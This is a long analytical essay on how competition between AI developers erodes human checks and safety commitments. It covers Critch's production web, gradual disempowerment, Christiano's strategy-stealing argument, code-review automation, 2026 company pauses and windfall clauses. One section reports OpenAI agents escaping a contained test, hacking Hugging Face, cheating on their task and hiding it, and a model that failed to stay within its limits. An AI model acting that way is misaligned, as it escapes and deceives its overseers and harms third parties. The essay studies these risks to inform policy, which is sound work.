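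If B does gain, A has to drop its own check or fall behind. Once both have dropped it, they get more done, but neither has gained on the other, and their researchers decide less than before. A cannot easily go back alone, because its output would fall to a ninth of B's. Its staff may also lose the skills that checking requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code.

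### Critch's production web

Decisions can move from people to AI even when every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, because owners ask their systems to stop waiting for approval. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) traces the same competitive pressure from single companies to the whole economy.

In his main story, technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon manages their staff for them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones make deals faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

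People lose influence gradually. For a long time goods are cheap and plentiful, so people have little to complain about, and it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

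Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies. Governments in that version demand more reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the others relax theirs. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever participants carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Making one company's AI safer, or even shutting the company down, might therefore change very little, because other companies would take its place.

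Keeping a person formally in charge may not help either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries tell officials to retaliate whenever an automated system reports an attack. A false alarm starts a war, just as it would have if the system had controlled the weapons.

How plausible these stories are depends on how strong the competitive pressure is. One reader objected that Critch assumes companies will always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can remain inefficient for years, and customers may object to dealing with machines. In 2021, Critch's personal judgement was that there was a 10% or greater chance this century that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance at most that a single agent would take over the world.

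### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives another reason people might lose influence. People steer companies and governments partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly by being needed. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses have to attract workers and sell things people want.

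If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers would have bought. Governments could similarly have less reason to serve their citizens. States have extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. A state that was funded by taxes on AI profits and had automated its army and administration could ignore its citizens and still function.

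Culture is their third example. Harmful ideas have always depended on people to spread them, and communities that adopted the most destructive ones tended to fail. That limit would weaken if AI systems could produce ideas and pass them on to each other.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive much of this change, because a company that insists on strict human oversight may become too slow to survive. Other incentives also favor replacing people with AI. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. And if people expect AI to take over a job, fewer will train for it, which makes it harder to keep people in that job later.

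Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may become richer while making a shrinking share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could look like success for a long time. Governments might try to prevent absolute disempowerment by redistributing income, but companies that profited from automation could use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

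In Critch's story, people lose track of what companies are doing, but in this one they could understand everything and still have nothing to bargain with. Better monitoring would therefore help less here, though it might show people what was happening while they still had some leverage.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The changes that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes could themselves interrupt that progress. For instance, if lost wages reduced demand so much that investors stopped paying for new data centres, automation might stall while people still held most of their influence. But AI-run businesses might buy enough from each other to keep the investment going.

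### Christiano's case for keeping your share

Christiano thinks people with aligned AI could compete without losing their influence, a view he sets out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts, so the first player can copy any winning strategy the second might have.

Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the misaligned AI, then each group should keep at least its 1%, so people as a whole should keep their 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

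An aligned AI can copy a rival's strategy without knowing what its owner ultimately wants. It can acquire money, security and other things that are useful for almost any purpose, then leave the owner to decide how to use them. This works only if aligned AI is about as capable as misaligned AI and keeps its owner in control of whatever it acquires.

In replies to Critch in 2021, Christiano applied the same idea to the production web. A company run by aligned AI would automate as fully as its competitors, join the same trading network and grow as quickly, but its profits would still belong to its shareholders. Competition can explain why companies produce and invest so much, but it doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them for their owners as they did to build factories.

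Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not just explain to the board where things were heading. Critch answered with an example in which the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The board comes to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, and tells the chief executive to carry on without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating in this way, but none manages to arrange it.

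Christiano replied that such a system is misaligned. Alignment research is meant to stop AI from keeping its owner satisfied day to day while moving further from what the owner really wants, or from behaving well only when someone can check. He therefore saw Critch's stories mainly as evidence that people should learn to build AI without these faults.

He thought the remaining cost of preserving human values would be very small. His example was someone who saves 95% of their income while the average person saves 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is only about 31%.) Keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a rich, automated economy much less than that.

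Carl Shulman largely agreed. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for roughly 40% of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. Honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that uncontrolled competition was likely to kill them, and their governments had the power to stop it. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove well over half of the risk, though he accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks.

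Christiano, too, limited his claim. He agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining, and that AI could create or worsen other threats to humanity. He also worried that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Where they part

The two sides disagree most clearly about how much growth an owner must give up to stay in control. Suppose the economy grows 10,000-fold, and one small owner accepts a slower rate of growth than everyone else:

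| Reduction in growth rate | Owner's wealth multiplies by | Share left, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 40% |
| 25% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 1% |

Christiano's savings example belongs in the first row. A company that had a person check everything might be closer to the last row, since even a gap much smaller than the ninefold one between A and B could halve its growth. But Christiano would call the comparison unfair, because an owner whose AI is aligned can skip the checks without losing influence. In his view, the hard part is making the AI trustworthy enough to leave unchecked.

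Wei Dai, who commented on the 2019 essay, suggested that AI serving people would still be at a disadvantage, because people misunderstand their own long-term interests and often cannot follow complicated strategies. An AI that respects its owner's mistakes may lose ground to one that has no owner. Christiano answered that the systems he had in mind would act on what their owners would prefer after reflection. That reduces the disadvantage, but it also delegates a lot to the AI, which has to interpret what its owner wants.

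They also disagree about whether alignment lasts without supervision. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Even after 10,000 steps, only 37% would be left. This calculation applies if small errors build up uncorrected. But a system that wanted to serve its owner might notice its errors and ask for help, and the errors would then shrink. It is uncertain which is closer to the truth, and a developer that has stopped checking would have trouble finding out.

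Another question is whether owners can agree on limits. Shulman's argument depends on governments seeing the danger in time. Critch thought each company's gain from loosening control might be too small to alarm a regulator, though the gains would add up. He also thought the parts of rival companies focused only on production could easily cooperate. Christiano doubted this, because an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose ground to one that charged for them.

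Christiano's objection is convincing against the end of Critch's story, since it is hard to see why thousands of obedient systems would let their owners suffocate. It is less convincing against Kulveit and colleagues, because it only explains how people could keep what they already own. Someone who lives on wages and owns almost nothing has little to keep once AI does their job. Christiano noted that taxes usually move much wealth from people who save a lot to people who save little, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have less reason to redistribute when they no longer depend on their citizens. Perfectly aligned AI could therefore preserve the total influence of human owners while most people lost theirs.

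### How much developers have delegated

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. That percentage is a poor measure of how many decisions AI makes, and it doesn't show who decided what to build.

Anthropic also reported a more relevant figure. Its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, and AI at least collaborated in more than 90%. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work, though Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work without understanding it. Anthropic's September 2026 post put the February figure below 1% and acknowledged that the company had used its own models to make the ratings. The increase may be real, but no outsider has confirmed it.

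Some employees say this already happens. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, describes having to ask a second copy of the company's model to read what the first produced. Anthropic has warned that if its staff cannot keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". These statements fit the first steps of the mechanism well, but they are too few to show how common the practice is.

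*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record, following 802 developers at a software company outside the frontier of AI development from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.) Ten months later, the company had nearly doubled its output, and it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

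The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved work without comment. Human review had become too slow for the amount of new code, and the company kept pace by relying on it less.

The quality of the code did not visibly suffer, as developers did not undo or fix changes more often than before. Perhaps the automated reviewers did the job well, or perhaps much of the human review had never caught anything. Any damage may also take longer to appear, for instance when nobody remembers how an old system works. Either of the first two explanations would make the change sensible for ordinary software.

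He and colleagues caution that most companies should expect a smaller effect, because developers in the study chose when to start using AI and the company placed no limit on how much they could use. The study also cannot show that competition caused the change, because the target came from inside the company and nobody recorded what its rivals were doing.

Using AI to review AI's work may not be enough to relieve the people still reviewing it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The tools may not help much, or the people with the most to review may have been the most likely to use them. Developers found it more useful when the company gave them time for review,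 caught problems earlier, and let them concentrate on the most important questions.

None of these figures measures loss of control in the sense that Critch or Kulveit and colleagues mean. The company that He and colleagues studied could require a person to review every change starting tomorrow, though this would probably slow its output. Evidence of a trap might be a developer that restored its checks and lost its customers as a result, or one that tried to restore them and found that nobody on its staff could still do the work.

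To detect the second problem, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the developer would have to stop work on it, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they could. Repeated failures would bring wider restrictions. Auditing only a sample would take much less work than checking everything, just as A loses much less time if it checks one experiment in ten. If B refused to take part, the audits would still slow A down, as would a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor.

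## What companies have done under pressure

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on a model if it could not put adequate protections in place. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, partly because of its competitors. But six months later, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks without waiting for any competitor to do the same.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made its promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it was supposed to pause development and deployment.

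Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It relies more on a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review. An appendix covers the company's commitments related to competitors. The AI news outlet Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. In a policy passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer contribute much to research on safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors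 are blazing ahead".

Developer A was in this position when it waited alone and got 0. Its restraint did little for the public, but Anthropic thinks its own restraint could leave the public worse off. A well-intentioned developer that believed this would keep developing AI even if it lost nothing by stopping.

The argument assumes that rivals would not slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm credibly commits to more caution. A company that will pause only when it is clearly ahead gives its rivals a much weaker commitment to respond to.

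People disagree about how much restraint Anthropic gave up. An employee who took significant responsibility for the change defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions allowed for this if other developers did not make similar commitments. A critic replied under the LessWrong copy of the post that a promise you can change at any time is not a commitment.

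If the critic is right, the promise was already loose before competition loosened it further. I still expect a public promise to have some force, because a company that breaks one has to explain why.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

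OpenAI would then be reasoning as A did when it took B's risk as its baseline. For misuse the reasoning has some merit, because a criminal who can use an unprotected model gains little from a second one. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also stops two companies from undercutting each other endlessly, since they cannot both be the safer one. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum standard for everyone else.

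Google DeepMind and Meta published related conditions in February 2025. Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that definition, Meta could find it easier to release a model once a rival had released an equally dangerous one.

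These clauses are good evidence that companies plan around their rivals, but not that any company has used one to cut a safeguard. Reports about testing come closer to showing that. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation could explain some of the difference, but it does little to catch dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

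### Pausing without a deal

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a contained test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents organised themselves to cheat on their task and concealed what they were doing. In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week training pause and tighter security (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

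OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents with its agents. According to the Associated Press, it stopped training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.

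Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace that summer. On November 30 it announced a longer list of measures, described in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next generation of models. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

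| Company | What it held back in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next models | At least six weeks, to January |
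| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

Most of these decisions came after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The company still pauses, but it chooses when and why, so rivals have less to rely on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

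OpenAI had reasons to pause that had little to do with good intentions. A company whose system has just attacked another business has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers. Askell and colleagues described how such pressures stop drug companies from skimping on safety, and they may have had a similar effect on OpenAI. OpenAI's pauses therefore suggest that competition in AI was at least partly mitigated in 2026, but they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if nothing had gone wrong.

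Anthropic's November delay is a better test, because Dario Amodei says that no incident prompted it. But outsiders cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also has not said that anyone will check the 14-day rule, which exempts safety work and lets the company decide what counts as safety work.

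There is some independent reason to believe the delay happened. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model to strengthen its protection against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the Tech Trenches post accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something.

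### What rivals did in the meantime

Google does not appear to have slowed down. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking blog post, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The post is a weak source for the exact number, but its general picture of rapid releases fits Google DeepMind's own announcement.

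OpenAI also stopped only briefly. According to the Spanish-language trade site Diario TI, by the end of November the company had moved on from the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated as high-risk for self-improvement.

Anthropic itself kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call to slow down, and updated its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. The November measures mostly affect models that customers had not yet seen.

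Did the companies that paused lose ground? Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably cost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Its revenue growth also slowed over the summer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous three months, and thinks the company struggled against OpenAI in that period. (Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI, and an S-1 is the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States.)

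Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's difficulties on things other than caution, including several Claude models that users disliked and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had paused some of its training in the same quarter and still did relatively well, so caution does not explain those difficulties. By late October, Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic clearly back in front.

The lead changed hands and then changed back within a few months, for reasons that had little to do with pauses. This somewhat supports the objection that a developer loses less by waiting alone than it fears, at least if the wait is short. But the harm from a pause in training appears late, because today's products come from training that finished months ago. If postponing pretraining to January hurts Anthropic, the harm should show when the delayed models would have gone on sale.

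### What a delay costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the gap to Chinese models is usually six to twelve months. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead and puts a company with a one-month lead behind its competitor.

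If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter and all of that growth came from new models, running six weeks behind schedule would leave revenue roughly 16% lower than if the company had stayed on schedule. In a quarter with revenue similar to the last one, that would be about $2.6 billion. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because some growth comes from customers who are only now adopting existing models. It could also be larger if customers who left for a rival did not come back.

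Anthropic can afford a loss of that size. Mowshowitz notes that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Fear of bankruptcy can make even a well-meaning developer race, but with these reserves it cannot explain much of Anthropic's behaviour over a few weeks.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in nine months but has promised to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, about 27 times as much. Many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. By ordering this much computing power, the company has bet on growing fast. Competition may have pushed it to sign the contracts, but the bet was partly its own choice, and it would now be under pressure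 to move quickly even without rivals.

A stock market listing adds another kind of pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

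Investors cannot simply order Anthropic to go faster, because its directors must weigh the company's public-benefit purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But shareholders can sell their shares, which could lower the price. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and would reduce the wealth of employees, who might then prefer to work for a rival. The founders could still choose not to speed up despite this pressure.

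Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened on the day it announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At a company value of $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $90 billion.

That day's trading is poor evidence that investors reward caution. The Tech Trenches post notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Nolan also describes rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. At most, the trading suggests that investors did not think six weeks would do much harm.

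AI stocks fell in September after the heads of several companies called for a general slowdown. Martin sees the market as a strong incentive against slowing down, even for leaders who sincerely want to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that weekend that safety concerns would delay his company's stock market listing. If OpenAI stays private for longer, it avoids some of this pressure, though it still needs investors.

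### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can make companies more careful as well as less. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push other companies to adopt it.

His main example is hiring. When someone turns down other offers because Anthropic has a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy published safety techniques, and public analyses of risk help outsiders judge the whole industry.

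In terms of the earlier models, a practice that attracts good researchers slows a developer less than it seems to, and may even speed it up. A and B would then both adopt it without any agreement. The recruiting benefit is greatest for practices that candidates can see and care about, just as customers pay mainly for the kinds of safety they notice. It would be smaller for an expensive anti-theft measure that only the security team knows about, and it is unlikely to persuade a rival to delay a profitable model by six months.

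Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a company in the lead has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has worked overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this induces others to do both. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how good the practices at the "top" are, and he considers them woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to pursue it from second place, where a company would push the pace less.

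He likes the hiring mechanism but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, which may give other companies a false impression of how much those practices matter to recruits. He still expects the effects to be good on the whole.

The evidence is mixed. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Amodei notes that a voluntary White House accord later called for similar steps across the industry. This looks like a good practice spreading quickly, but it came just after a frightening accident and under public scrutiny, so hiring may have had little to do with it.

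However, the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported that the capability of the company's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. If the rate did double, Anthropic would have advanced almost 1.8 times as far in a year as it did at the old pace, even if it had stopped all progress for six weeks instead of delaying only pretraining.

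METR's visit also shows how competition limits openness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, attributes the redactions to commercial reasons. Other companies can follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators, but the public gets less of the detailed risk analysis that is supposed to help it judge the industry.

We don't know how fast other developers would have moved without Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI had plenty of reasons to race each other, so Mowshowitz's criticism is not conclusive. But most of the race models suggest that adding a strong competitor makes things worse, and none of them includes an effect like the one Amodei describes. Amodei's case therefore depends on how often rivals have adopted a burdensome practice because Anthropic did so first, and the main evidence so far is his own account of conversations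 with recruits.

### Would they have acted differently without rivals?

Competition only partly explains why Anthropic in 2026 withdrew its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company also wanted more flexibility than a rule that either stops training or does not. Anthropic might have relaxed such a rule even without rivals, perhaps because it was impatient to see the technology's benefits or wanted the revenue, but we cannot test this.

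Companies also gain by blaming their rivals. "We had to keep up" sounds better than "we wanted the money" or "we thought the risk was fine", and no outsider can prove it false. Companies can also gain by advertising their sacrifices. The Tech Trenches post notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly appeared close to a product launch or financing event, though it acknowledges that nobody can show the company timed them. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that when Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down.

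If rivalry limits caution, a company should be more cautious when it is further ahead, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months when, by its own account, it was several months ahead. In a closer race, it delayed pretraining by six weeks. This fits the prediction, but two cases are very few, and Anthropic may have delayed Mythos longer simply because it thought Mythos was more dangerous.

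In a stag hunt, a developer should become more willing to slow down when it sees its rivals do so. Anthropic's delay fits this pattern because it came after OpenAI's pauses, but both companies were also reacting to the same series of alarming incidents.

Google's conduct is harder to explain. Martin reports that its leadership also agreed with Amodei's call in September. Over the next two months, both of its main American rivals held something back, while Google kept releasing models. Google may have doubted that their restraint was real or would last, since it could not verify either pause. It may also have seen a chance to take the lead, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. Or it may have judged its own models safe enough to release, in which case competition had little influence on its decision.

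## Changing what winning and losing are worth

A company is more likely to slow down if it would gain less from racing or lose less by slowing down. Several proposals aim to change these incentives without limiting how fast any developer may go. They would share the winner's gains, commit a developer to helping its rival, reduce the number of developers, or make developers pay for the harm they cause.

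### What makes cooperation easier

In their paper on responsible development, Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make developers more willing to cooperate. One is trust that the others will cooperate too. The other four concern payoffs, and the stag hunt between A and B shows how each one works. In that game, A gets 3 if both wait, 0 if it waits alone, 2 if it races alone and 1 if both race, so it waits if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to wait.

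| Condition | Change in A's payoffs | How likely B must be to wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| Shared upside | Waiting together rises from 3 to 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Waiting alone rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone falls from 2 to 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Racing together falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

In the original game, A gains 1 by waiting if B also waits and loses 1 if B races. Each change either doubles the gain or halves the loss, so A needs less trust in B to wait. If B knows this, it has more reason to trust A. Trust can also break down in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiving an apparent breach that may have been a mistake.

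Small changes do much less in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5. Raising the value of waiting together from 3 to 4 still leaves racing better, however much A trusts B. Raising the value of waiting alone can even backfire. If it were worth 2, A would wait only if it thought B was less than 33% likely to wait. More trust would then make A race, because it would expect to win easily.

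### Giving away part of the prize

The most direct way to reduce the advantage of racing is to shrink the gap between winning and losing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this might achieve. In its main example, three racing labs face a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with about 4% if they all moved at the pace that was jointly best for them. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates more than 90% of the difference between these two risks, or 69% if the racing risk is 25%.

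These figures depend on Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. He makes the contest strong enough to produce that result. Removing the contest also has less effect if he first makes each lab bear all the risk it creates. Averaged over both orders of making these changes, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap in the main example and 44% in the less dangerous one. Sharing the prize still looks promising if the contest is anywhere near as strong as he assumes.

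A *windfall clause* is a promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly as a way to spread the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues and finds that it can also make the race safer.

The winner gives a share *t* of the prize to good causes. *Donation enmity*, *g*, measures how bad a developer thinks this is, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The developers then behave as if their enmity toward each other had been multiplied by

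(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tg*).

This is less than 1 for any pledge, as long as developers would rather give the money away than suffer a disaster. In the earlier example, A had a lead of 0.3, enmity was 0.5 and the risk of disaster was 40%. If donation enmity is 0.2, the clause has these effects:

| Share pledged | Risk of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 24% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
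| 46% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A gains by giving away almost half its prize, because B no longer has a reason to overtake A with an unsafe system. If A gives away more than that, it loses more money without becoming any safer.

When A and B are exactly level, the clause helps only if they pledge everything, because any smaller pledge leaves some advantage in winning. A smaller pledge would probably help in a race where luck mattered more.

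Developers are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Suppose they don't yet know who is ahead, their capabilities will fall between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.5. Two developers would pledge everything if donation enmity were at most about 0.4, and with five developers the limit rises to about 0.67. The five would sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the prize than give it away themselves, because the race without a clause is so dangerous.

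The clause could take effect only once every competitor had signed, to stop developers from leaving the sacrifice to others. This would protect A from pledging alone, but would let a single company block the arrangement.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* calls the pledge credible because developers usually still prefer having the clause after they learn who is ahead. But this covers only the period before someone wins. Once A has won safely, it has already benefited from the clause and would do better to keep the money. By then, A might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. B doubted A's promise of an even split because of the same commitment problem.

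The clause can still help when AI is aligned, because developers can still compete over the prize and cut precautions against theft and misuse. But alignment might make them less willing to sign. In the model, a leader that would be perfectly safe anyway only loses by joining, so a company that thought alignment had removed the danger would refuse. Money is also easier to share through the clause than control. If B mainly fears what A would do with superintelligence, a large donation to good causes will not reassure it much.

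Tan considers giving the loser a share of the prize. In his earlier example, deployment cost 10, the probability of safety was 80%, and a disaster cost each player 100. Going first was better whenever AGI was worth more than 12.5, but AGI had to be worth 62.5 to justify the cost and the risk to both players together. The loser would have to receive 40% of the prize for the first threshold to match the second. If a disaster cost each player 1,000, that share would have to be about 49%. A larger possible disaster therefore requires more sharing, but never more than an even split.

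### Stopping to help a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

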